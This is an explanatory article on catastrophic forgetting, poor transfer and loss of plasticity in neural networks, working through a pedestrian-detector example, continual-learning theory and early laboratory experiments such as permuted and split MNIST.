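# Catastrophic forgetting and poor transfer in deep learning, and their consequences for safety-critical control

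## What forgetting and transfer mean in a neural network

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training a neural network on later ones. A task here is a set of inputs and correct outputs, or an environment and a reward, that a network trains on for a time. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 in very small networks, and it still occurs in large modern ones. Networks also often transfer poorly, meaning that they do well on the kind of data they trained on but worse on data from other sources. Both problems matter most when a network controls a car, an aircraft or an industrial plant.

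The running example is a pedestrian detector. Its developers train it on street images from Germany, some months later on images from the United States, and then on images from Singapore. They want one network that finds people in all three countries.

### Shared weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The last layer outputs numbers such as the probability that a given box contains a pedestrian. The weights store everything the network has learned. The network processes nearly every image with the same weights, so none are reserved for German pedestrians. Even a small image classifier in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*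 (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had about 1.1 million weights.

The weights start out random. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output lies from the correct answer, and calculus then gives the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

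The training program repeats this over small batches of examples, many thousands of times.

The update rule uses only the current batch and does nothing to protect the network's answers on other examples. This is harmless if each example is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out is an assumption of most supervised learning. Developers meet this assumption by shuffling the data. If German, American and Singaporean images are mixed together, every batch is a rough sample of the whole. If one step then damages the answers on German streets, German images in the next few batches push the weights back.

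### What changes when tasks arrive one at a time

Now suppose the network trains on the images one country at a time. While it trains on American streets, no batch contains a German street, so the loss no longer reflects new errors on German streets and later steps don't correct them.

A toy detector with two weights shows this. Its output is w1 × (upright shape) + w2 × (legs), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output should be 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else. The German training example is a pedestrian with both features. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at w1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.5, which gives the correct output of 1. The American example is a mailbox, which is upright but has no legs. Only w1 affects that output, so training drives w1 to 0. The output for the mailbox is then 0, but the output for the German pedestrian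 has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights w1 = 0, w2 = 1 give the correct output for both examples, and training that alternates between the two reaches those weights. The detector therefore forgot the pedestrian because of the order of the examples, rather than a lack of capacity.

Interference occurs when a weight change that helps one task changes the network's outputs on another. It can also help the second task if both need similar weight changes.

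Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured how the order of training data affects accuracy on twenty tasks made from handwritten digits, with the digits of each task rotated by a different angle. With five passes over the data, a plain network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 when the data was shuffled and 0.43 when the tasks came in sequence. With a single pass, the figures were 0.83 and 0.53, so the extra training raised accuracy on shuffled data but lowered it on sequential tasks.

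Continual learning is the name for training on a sequence of tasks, or on changing data, with the aim of keeping earlier abilities.

### Forgetting, poor transfer and loss of plasticity

In the running example, forgetting means that the detector finds fewer pedestrians in the same German test images after its American training than it did before. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports a real case. An object detector moved from daytime to night images by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on narrower data) lost 7.47 points of average precision on daytime images, ending at 28.76. In *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across several styles of image. When they retrained the whole detector on each new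 style, its ability to locate objects at all dropped sharply on the other styles.

How much a network forgets depends on what changes between tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, separate domain-incremental learning, where the labels stay the same and only the inputs change, from class-incremental learning, where each task adds new labels. The pedestrian detector is an example of domain-incremental learning, which usually causes milder forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a fixed set of labels keeps the network from confusing old classes with new ones. But the two kinds can overlap. Highway images contain very few pedestrians, and *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022) notes that a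 detector that moves from city streets to highways is prone to lose pedestrians as a category, even though the label remains.

Poor transfer can occur without further training. Suppose the developers finish the German phase and ship the detector to Los Angeles unchanged. If it performs worse there, the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports almost exactly this test. On Los Angeles street images, one specialised detector had an average miss rate of 4.1 percent when it had trained on images from the same collection, and 10.2 percent when it had trained on images from Germany and neighbouring countries. A general-purpose object detector's miss rate rose much less, from 6.2 to 8.8 percent. The gap was far larger on the European images, where the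 specialised detector missed 8.8 percent after training in Europe and 41.4 percent after training in Los Angeles. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to how few people appear in the Los Angeles images.

A transfer failure can have a mundane cause. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a car detector that scored 68.9 on German data. It scored 12.3 on American data, where a detector trained locally scored 67.9. Most of the gap came from car size, since American cars are longer, and a simple correction for average size closed much of it. A change of location does not always hurt performance this much. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests on shifted data, an image classifier for driving scenes lost one point of accuracy when the location changed (87.9 to 86.9 percent), though classifying a scene is easier than drawing boxes around the people in it.

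Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training, regardless of how well it remembers old ones. Suppose the developers have trained the detector on dozens of countries in turn and now add Brazil. If it ends up worse on Brazilian streets than a new network trained on the same Brazilian images, it has lost plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, which was no harder than the first, they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse. Long training need not have this effect. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found the decline much smaller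 when tasks change gradually, whereas most laboratory tests use abrupt switches.

### Frozen models and long conversations

Late in a long conversation, a chatbot can seem to forget what the user wrote at the start. This is not one of the three failures, because the model's weights don't change. A language model works from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. Its reply ignores earlier messages if they have fallen outside the window or if the model makes little use of them among the other text. In a new conversation, the same model is as able as before. Praise or correction during a chat doesn't change the weights either. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that the "memories" some chatbots keep about a user are notes in a separate database, which the model can look up.

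The chatbot is typical in this respect. Dohare and colleagues write that in almost all applications, developers switch learning off before the network goes into use. A model whose weights do not change during use is called frozen. It cannot forget anything more or lose plasticity, so poor transfer is the only one of the three failures that can still affect it. A frozen driving model that never leaves Germany can still transfer poorly, because the streets there can change.

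Freezing a model prevents further forgetting only until the next update, and most products get updates. A frozen model may already have forgotten some of what it learned during its last round of fine-tuning before release, and the next version may forget other things. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to take in a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Gradient descent works well when the data are shuffled together like this, but retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars each time.

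A few experimental systems keep adjusting their weights while in use. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model trained only in Boston planned paths with an average error of 0.61 metres on Boston recordings and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Adapting to the Singapore data as it arrived cut the errors to between 0.90 and 1.25 metres, which removed about a tenth to a third of the added error. Wang and colleagues list this kind of adaptation among the sources of forgetting, so using it to improve transfer adds a risk that a model with fixed weights does not have.

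### The performance matrix

To put numbers on all this, researchers test the network on every task after each phase of training, including tasks it has not reached yet. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato arranged the scores in a matrix, R(i, j), the score on task j after training through task i. For the pedestrian detector, with invented scores for the share of test images it gets right, the matrix might look like this:

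| After training through | Germany | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| United States | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Singapore | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The diagonal shows the detector's score on each country just after training there. Forgetting appears down the German column, where the score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 to 0.40 as the detector trains on other countries. Entries above the diagonal are scores on countries it has not yet trained on.

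Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after later training. With T tasks, it compares the last row with the diagonal:

backward transfer = the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) for i = 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1

The average change here is [(0.40 − 0.95) + (0.70 − 0.94)] / 2 = −0.395. A negative value means forgetting, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the earlier tasks.

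Forward transfer is the performance on a task not yet trained, compared with that of an untrained network. If b(i) is the score of a randomly initialised network on task i:

forward transfer = the sum of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) for i = 2 to T, divided by T − 1

With an untrained baseline of 0.10 for every country, this gives a forward transfer of [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.35 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.225. The positive value means that German training made the detector better on American streets than it would be with random weights. But a detector that gets only 30 percent of American images right is still useless there, so forward transfer can be positive even when the detector transfers too poorly to keep pedestrians safe.

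Backward transfer also has to be interpreted alongside accuracy. In the rotated-digit experiment, it was −0.08 after one pass through the data and −0.40 after five. The network's accuracy on each task just after learning it, calculated from the averages, was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The network forgot less with one pass partly because it had not learned the tasks as well.

Some papers, such as *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), still use these measures with the same baseline, but others use the same names for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware, averages over every pair of tasks and subtracts no baseline from forward transfer. This would change the detector's figures to −0.38 and 0.283. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead compares the score on each task just after training with the score of a separate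 network trained on that task alone. If such networks scored 0.95 in each country, forward transfer would be −0.015. Transfer figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formulas.

### Stability against plasticity

Freezing the detector's weights would stop it from forgetting Germany, but would also prevent it from learning Singapore. This is an example of the stability-plasticity trade-off. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge when new data arrives, and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. The two often conflict because stability requires limiting changes to the same weights that must change for the network to adapt. They do not always conflict. In the toy detector, one pair of weights worked for both tasks, but training on the tasks in sequence did not find it.

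Because of this trade-off, a network can also get a good backward transfer score by failing to learn. Once it stops learning, it no longer overwrites what it learned earlier, so its score stays near zero, as it would for a network that learns well and forgets nothing. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about very long training sequences and recommends also checking accuracy on the latest tasks.

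Researchers can learn why performance drops from mathematical theory, laboratory experiments, fine-tuning runs on large models and studies of network internals, because they control the training and can vary one thing at a time. Tests on data from elsewhere, experiments with control systems and records from hospitals and roads can show how much performance drops under conditions closer to real use, but the cause is usually less certain.

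## What theory predicts about forgetting and transfer

Calculus gives a rule for whether one small training step on a new task will hurt an old one. The step moves the weights by −s times the gradient of the new loss, where s is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the old loss as follows:

change in old loss ≈ −s × (gradient of old loss · gradient of new loss)

The dot between the gradients is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the step raises the old loss while lowering the new one. If they are at right angles, the old loss barely changes.

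The toy detector illustrates the rule. Let the loss be half the squared error, and suppose that American training has lowered w1 from 0.5 to 0.4, while w2 remains 0.5. The output for the German pedestrian is 0.9 instead of 1, so the gradient of the German loss is (−0.1, −0.1). The output for the mailbox is 0.4 instead of 0, so the gradient of the American loss is (0.4, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is −0.04, so an American training step with a learning rate of 0.01 should raise the German loss by about 0.0004. The exact increase is 0.000408.

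The rule covers only one small step. At the end of German training, the German loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the rule predicts no damage from the first American step. The damage comes from a smaller term that the rule leaves out, which depends on how sharply the German loss curves upwards. After that first step, the two gradients are opposed and the rule applies. A family of remedies called gradient projection removes the harmful part of each step. But to predict how much a network forgets over a whole phase of training, theorists need a model whose training they can solve exactly.

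### Each task as a projection

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) solves such a model. Its motivating example is also a pedestrian detector that trains in one country at a time. The paper replaces the network with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features, and makes three assumptions. First, each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many weight settings fit it perfectly. Second, at least one setting, w*, fits every task. Third, training on each task continues until the error on that task is zero.

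In a linear model, the gradient for an example is a multiple of the example itself. Training on one example therefore moves the weights in a straight line along the direction of that example, and stops when the output is correct. This line meets the set of correct weight settings at a right angle, so training ends at the nearest setting that fits the task. The same holds for tasks with many examples. Mathematicians call such a move a projection, and it gives a short formula:

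new weights − w* = P × (old weights − w*)

Here P is the projection for the new task. A projection never makes a distance longer, so the weights never get farther from w*, but the model can still forget. In the toy detector, w* is (0, 1). German training ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from w*, and American training then ends at (0, 0.5), which is 0.5 from w*. The weights are now closer to a setting that works for both countries, but the answer for the German pedestrian has become wrong.

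How much the model forgets depends on the angle between the tasks. Let task 1 be the example x1 = (1, 0) and task 2 the example x2 = (cos a, sin a), so that a is the angle between them. Let w* again be (0, 1), which makes the correct outputs 0 and sin a. The starting weights (0, 0) already fit task 1. On task 2 they give 0 instead of sin a, so training moves them a distance of sin a along x2, to (sin a cos a, sin² a). The output on task 1 is now sin a cos a instead of 0.

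If training then returns to task 1 and goes on to task 2 again, the error on task 1 after this second round is cos² a times what it was before. Every further round multiplies it by cos² a again:

| Angle between tasks | Error on task 1 after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 30° | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.0002 | about 0 |
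| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one round, the error is largest at 45 degrees. It is small for nearly identical tasks, because the second requires only a small change, and for unrelated tasks, because the change hardly affects the first. With repetition, the error halves each round at 45 degrees but shrinks by only 3 percent at 10 degrees, so after ten rounds the more similar pair has by far the larger error.

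Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the squared error averaged over the tasks, so the error of 0.5 at 45 degrees becomes 0.125. When tasks have many examples, several angles describe how two tasks are oriented relative to each other. Evron and colleagues proved that the model is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the correct outputs are, if and only if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

### The order of the tasks

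With more than two tasks, a bad order can make a linear model forget almost everything. For example, 91 tasks of the same kind could each be rotated by one degree from the one before, so that the last is at 90 degrees to the first. Each projection shortens the gap between the weights and w* by only 0.015 percent, and the gap turns with the tasks. After the last task, the error on task 1 is 0.99. Training on only the first task and then the last would leave that error at 0. Evron and colleagues used the same principle to build a harsher sequence and proved that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1, the largest value possible in their model, when each task appears only once.

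Forgetting fades if the tasks keep coming back. For a fixed cycle of T tasks, where T is at least three, Evron and colleagues proved that the worst-case forgetting after k phases of training is at most T²/√k and at least about T²/(65k), once the number of cycles exceeds the number of tasks. With ten tasks and 1,000 phases, the lower limit is 0.0015 and the upper limit is 3.2. That upper limit is uninformative because forgetting can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 only after a million phases.

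If each phase instead uses a task picked at random, the expected forgetting after k phases is at most 9 × (spare weights)/k, however many tasks there are. The number of spare weights is the number of weights minus the average number of independent examples in a task. With ten spare weights and 1,000 phases, the limit is 0.09. A large network has millions of spare weights, so this limit would be useless for it too.

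Later work removed the dependence on the number of weights. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that forgetting under random order falls at least as fast as 1 divided by the fourth root of k. They also proved that random order alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences, even if no task repeats. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, list the improvements since then. When tasks can repeat, the guarantee is now proportional to 1/k, which is the best possible. Halving the guaranteed limit on forgetting now takes twice as many phases, instead of 16 times as many under the fourth-root guarantee.

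These results explain why training on shuffled data protects a network from forgetting and training on tasks in sequence doesn't, at least when a single weight setting, w*, fits every task. They are less useful to a developer who can't choose the order of the tasks or repeat them, because the company enters Brazil after Singapore and won't return to Germany for another round of training. If two countries required different outputs for the same input, w* would not exist, and no order of training could satisfy both.

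### Spare capacity

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model with two tasks to test the common hope that a model with enough spare weights can retain every task. The second task is the first with a share α of its input dimensions scrambled by a random rotation, so the tasks are identical at α = 0 and every dimension is scrambled at α = 1. The paper's formula gives the worst-case forgetting, averaged over random rotations and scaled by the size of the data and the solution.

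When the model has just enough weights to fit one task, forgetting is 2α, where α is the fraction of dimensions scrambled between tasks. It rises steadily from 0 for identical tasks to 2 for completely scrambled ones. When the model has vastly more weights than it needs, forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which is zero for both identical and completely scrambled tasks and peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are scrambled. Spare weights therefore greatly reduce forgetting, but they never eliminate it for tasks of medium similarity. For completely scrambled tasks, the predicted forgetting is 0.875 with twice as many weights as one task needs and 0.119 with ten times as many.

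"Completely different" tasks created by random rotation interfere strongly in a small model and hardly at all in a large one, because the angle between an original example and its rotated version depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the angle averages about 45 degrees, which is the worst angle in the table above. In thousands of dimensions, it is almost always close to 90 degrees. This explains why the result for small models seems to contradict the 2022 finding by Evron and colleagues that unrelated tasks cause no forgetting.

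Goldfarb and colleagues tested this pattern in small neural networks by shuffling a square of pixels in the middle of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits and letters. Networks with 400 neurons per layer forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less when the whole image was shuffled. In networks with 20 or 40 neurons per layer, forgetting peaked less sharply, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it. These results broadly agree with the theory, but the theory covers only two tasks and measures spare capacity by counting weights in a linear model, which isn't the same as the width of a deep network.

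### Features and rules in wide networks

Unlike a linear model, a deep network turns the raw input into features, such as edges and shapes, before its last layer combines them. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky extended the theory to deep networks in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2025; journal version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, February 2026). They used methods from statistical physics, which describes huge numbers of particles by a few averages, such as temperature. They similarly describe the relation between two tasks by a few numbers called order parameters.

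The results for a network with one shared output layer are exact when the layers are infinitely wide. The inner layers of a very wide network hardly change during training, so a simplified version of the theory fixes them at their random starting values and trains only the last layer. The network is then a linear model again, with the features computed by the inner layers in place of raw inputs. The simplified theory also assumes that training, like a projection, picks the solution closest to the previous weights.

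Forgetting then depends on two similarities:

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Shan and colleagues define two similarity measures using each task's "rule", the last-layer weights that the network would learn from that task alone. Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the rules rely on features that the inputs of both tasks share. Rule similarity measures how much the two rules agree on what those shared features mean. Forgetting is the squared error on the first task's training data, divided by the error of a network that always outputs 0.

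For example, two tasks might use the same 100 images, labeled +1 or −1, with 25 of the labels reversed in the second task. All features are shared, so the relevant-feature similarity is 1. The labels match on 75 images and differ on 25, so the rule similarity is (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5, and the formula gives a forgetting of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. After the second task, the network outputs the new labels, so it is off by 2 from the first task's labels on 25 images. The squared errors add up to 25 × 4 = 100, or 1 per image, which matches the formula.

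Forgetting can therefore be low for two reasons: the tasks may use the same features in nearly the same way, or they may use different features. It is 0.10 in the first case, with a relevant-feature similarity of 0.80 and a rule similarity of 0.75, and also in the second, with values of 0.10 and 0.05. Forgetting is high when the tasks share features but apply different rules to them. The toy detector has this problem, since an upright shape is evidence of a pedestrian in the German example but belongs to a mailbox in the American one.

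The formula accurately predicted forgetting on task sequences that Shan and colleagues made from photographs, handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. The amount of overlap between the inputs, regardless of the labels, had almost no effect on forgetting. If this also holds for street images, developers can't estimate how much a detector will forget just from how similar two countries' streets look.

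Over longer sequences of tasks, forgetting of the first task rises and then levels off. Two sequences with the same forgetting after one new task can end with very different amounts. For example, if forgetting is 0.05 after one new task, the curve that Shan and colleagues fitted levels off at 0.13 if it flattens over about two tasks, and at 1.03 if it flattens over about twenty. They found that forgetting levelled off quickly when the tasks were similar and built up slowly when the tasks were dissimilar.

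The number of layers has a mixed effect on forgetting. Shan and colleagues compared networks with one to nine hidden layers. On every standard task sequence, deeper networks forgot less after one new task because the tasks conflicted less in the deeper networks' features. But forgetting in deeper networks also kept building up over more tasks. The final level of forgetting changed much less with depth, and may be lowest at an intermediate number of layers.

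The theory describes networks in the infinitely wide limit, where features barely change, so it explains little about networks that learn by substantially changing their features. It also assumes that all tasks have the same number of examples and that every pair of tasks in a long sequence is related in the same way, so a developer can't use it to find the best order of countries. Studies of large language models use a different predictor, the KL divergence, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's outputs.

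### When old tasks survive and new learning fails

A network can also have a separate output layer for each task, as long as the current task is known. Training on Singapore then does not change the German output layer, so only changes to the shared inner layers can cause forgetting. Shan and colleagues analysed this design mainly for two tasks and one hidden layer, with a very strong penalty on changes to the shared weights. The outcome depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In their calculation, both numbers grow without limit while the load stays fixed.

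At a load below 1, the new output layer can fit the new task by itself, so the shared weights don't change and the network forgets nothing. The error on new test images is moderate at low loads but grows without limit as the load approaches 1.

Above a load of 1, the shared weights have to change. Up to a critical load, they change only in ways that don't affect the old output layer's results, so the network performs the old task as well as before. It also fits the second task's training examples perfectly but fails completely on that task's test images, because its features haven't adapted to the task and the new output layer compensates with enormous weights. Shan and colleagues call this catastrophic anterograde interference, where "anterograde" means that earlier learning harms later learning. Beyond the critical load, the network generalises on the second task but partly forgets the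 first.

The critical load is 1 divided by the square of a third order parameter, the overall similarity of the tasks. For two pairs of tasks made from handwritten digits, with similarities of 0.81 and 0.56, the critical loads were 1.51 and 3.19. With 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples per task, the load is 2. This is above the critical load for the more similar pair, so the network learns the second task but forgets some of the first. It is below the critical load for the less similar pair, so the network remembers the first task but learns nothing useful about the second. If the similarity is negative, new learning fails at every load above 1.

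This is an extreme case of the stability-plasticity trade-off. Backward transfer and the training error on the new task would both be zero, so the failure would show up only on test images from the new task. But the failure depends on the very strong penalty. With a weaker one, Shan and colleagues found a compromise in which the test error on each task stayed close to that of a network trained on that task alone.

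### Why a guarantee against forgetting needs memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what any algorithm would need in order never to forget. For each task, they define the set of weight settings that perform well enough, using any criterion, such as an error below 5 percent. After every task, an algorithm that never forgets must have weights that lie in the overlap of the sets for all tasks so far. To find such weights, it can use only the current task's data and whatever it stored earlier.

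Finding a point in the overlap of two sets is at least as hard as deciding whether they overlap at all. Knoblauch and colleagues cite proofs that this decision is NP-complete for certain families of shapes, including polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. They conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their example is a linear model that must stay within a fixed error on every training example. This linear case is manageable, though, if the developers keep the old data, because each training example adds only two linear inequalities, and linear programming can quickly find a point that satisfies a long list of them.

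The argument about memory is easier to apply. After German training, every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 works for the toy detector. A later task may rule out all but one of these pairs, as the mailbox does by leaving only (0, 1). An algorithm that stores only its current weights, (0.5, 0.5), can't determine which other pairs still work for Germany. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an algorithm that never forgets must have what they call perfect memory: it must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equally good weight settings that still pass all earlier tasks. In the toy detector, the single German example is enough to recover the whole line of solutions, so perfect memory need not be a complete archive.

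According to Knoblauch and colleagues, this explains why replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training, had done better in comparisons than penalties on changing the weights. Replay keeps an approximate copy of the earlier tasks, while a penalty, such as the one in elastic weight consolidation, relies on an often incorrect assumption about where the passing sets overlap.

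The theorems concern methods guaranteed to work on every possible sequence of tasks, with almost no limits on what the tasks can be. German and American streets have a lot in common, and the developers of a driving system might accept slightly worse performance in one country. The theorems don't rule out that, on tasks like these, a method with imperfect memory that needs little computation may forget very little. In the linear model, for example, plain gradient descent stores only its weights, yet its forgetting fades when the tasks keep recurring.

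### A ceiling on transfer error

For transfer, the best-known result is an inequality from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, for example whether a cropped street image shows a pedestrian. The source is the kind of data the classifier trained on and the target is the kind it meets in use:

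target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence compares the source and target images by how often two classifiers disagree on each set. It is twice the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any pair of classifiers of the type in question can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

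The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint one. On target images, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the joint one is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on target images is at most their disagreement on source images plus half the divergence. On source images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

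Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 percent of German crops, half the divergence between Germany and Los Angeles is 0.12, and the best joint classifier has errors of 1 percent in Germany and 2 percent in Los Angeles. The first classifier's error in Los Angeles is then at most 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.20. The actual error could be much lower, such as 0.04, because the divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers, which may be very different from the trained classifier and the best joint one, and because the proof assumes that errors never overlap. If half the divergence were 0.6, the upper bound would be 0.68, which is higher than the 0.5 error expected from random guessing between two classes.

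Developers can estimate the divergence without labelling any images from Los Angeles. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related divergence can be calculated from how well the best classifier tells source images from target images. If that classifier gets 40 percent of each collection wrong, half of this related divergence is 0.2, and if it gets 10 percent wrong, half is 0.8.

An estimate from a finite sample needs a safety margin, however. The margin grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 images from each place, the formula in the paper gives a margin of about 2 at 95 percent confidence, which is larger than the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 60 million images from each place. Large neural networks generally have much higher VC dimensions, so the strict guarantee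 is of little practical use for them.

Unlabelled images also aren't enough to determine λ. Suppose that German annotators label cyclists as pedestrians and American annotators don't, and that cyclists make up 6 percent of the crops from each country. Any classifier that always gives the same image the same label must be wrong about each cyclist under one country's labels or the other's. So λ is at least 0.06, even if the two sets of images are indistinguishable.

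The inequality holds for every classifier of the given type, whatever its training history, so it also limits forgetting. After training on American crops, the classifier's error on German crops is at most its error on American crops plus the same half-divergence and the same λ. These two terms are the same in both directions, but transfer is often better in one direction than the other. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, the specialised detector transferred far worse from Los Angeles to Europe than from Europe to Los Angeles. A detector's miss rates are not quite the errors in the inequality, but if they were, the detector trained in Los Angeles would have the smaller maximum error, because it missed fewer pedestrians in its own region.

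## Laboratory experiments on small networks trained in sequence

Psychologists found catastrophic forgetting while testing whether neural networks could model human memory. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network single-digit addition in two stages, roughly as a child might learn it. The first stage covered the 17 sums that contain a 1, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7. Once it had learned these, the network trained on the 17 sums that contain a 2. After a single training trial on the second set, it could no longer do the first, and its answers were often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. In that same trial, its performance also got much worse on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though they belonged to both sets.

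McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words and new partners. People still remembered about half of the old partners afterwards, but the network could produce almost none of them. It tended to give the new partner instead, even though its input included a signal for which list was meant. When the network trained on both lists together, it learned both. McCloskey and Cohen tried more neurons, different step sizes, extra training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

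Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (1990). His networks learned to reproduce each item they received, and a close match between input and output counted as recognising the item. One trial with new material was enough to damage a network's memory of items it had learned well. Items learned in groups held up better than items learned singly, but the losses were still large, and adding neurons didn't reduce them. The networks also got worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people get better. This happens because a network that has learned to copy many inputs can copy almost any input, including items it hasn't studied.

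Robert French reviewed a decade of this work in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) and attributed forgetting to overlapping representations. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in the network's inner layers. Most networks spread each input over many neurons, and each neuron helps to represent many inputs, so training on a new input interferes with the old ones that use the same neurons. A lookup table avoids this problem because adding a row doesn't change the others, but it has no output for an input it doesn't contain. The overlap that makes a pedestrian detector forget also lets it recognise a pedestrian it has never seen, so a network with no overlap would transfer very badly.

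### Permuted and split images

The early networks had only dozens of neurons. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, tested whether more modern networks still forget. They used three pairs of tasks: handwritten digits followed by the same digits with their pixels shuffled, reviews of two kinds of product, and digits paired with product reviews. Networks forgot in all three. They forgot less when trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, but the best dropout networks were often larger, which may explain part of the advantage. The best activation function (the simple function each neuron applies to its input) changed from one pair of tasks to the next.

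The shuffled digits became a standard test called permuted MNIST, after the collection the digits come from. Each task applies its own random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement is equally hard for it, and researchers can easily create a thousand tasks of the same difficulty. The other common test splits the classes of one collection into groups. Split MNIST has five tasks: telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

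### Whether the network is told the task

Two laboratories can run split MNIST on the same network and get opposite results, depending on what they ask at test time. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias sorted this out in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). In the task-incremental setting, the network knows which pair of digits an image comes from and only has to choose between those two. In the domain-incremental setting, it doesn't know the pair, and has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. In the class-incremental setting, it has to say which of the ten digits it sees. Their results for a network with no protection against forgetting were as follows:

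| Setting | Accuracy from guessing | Trained in sequence | Trained on all digits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental (task known) | 50% | 87% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental (task unknown) | 50% | 59% | 98% |
| Class-incremental (new classes added) | 10% | 20% | 98% |

The 20 percent in the last row is what a network would score if it got every 8 and 9 right and every other digit wrong. Every training image in the final task is an 8 or a 9, so raising the outputs for those two digits and lowering the others reduces the loss whatever the image looks like. The network ends up classifying every image as an 8 or a 9.

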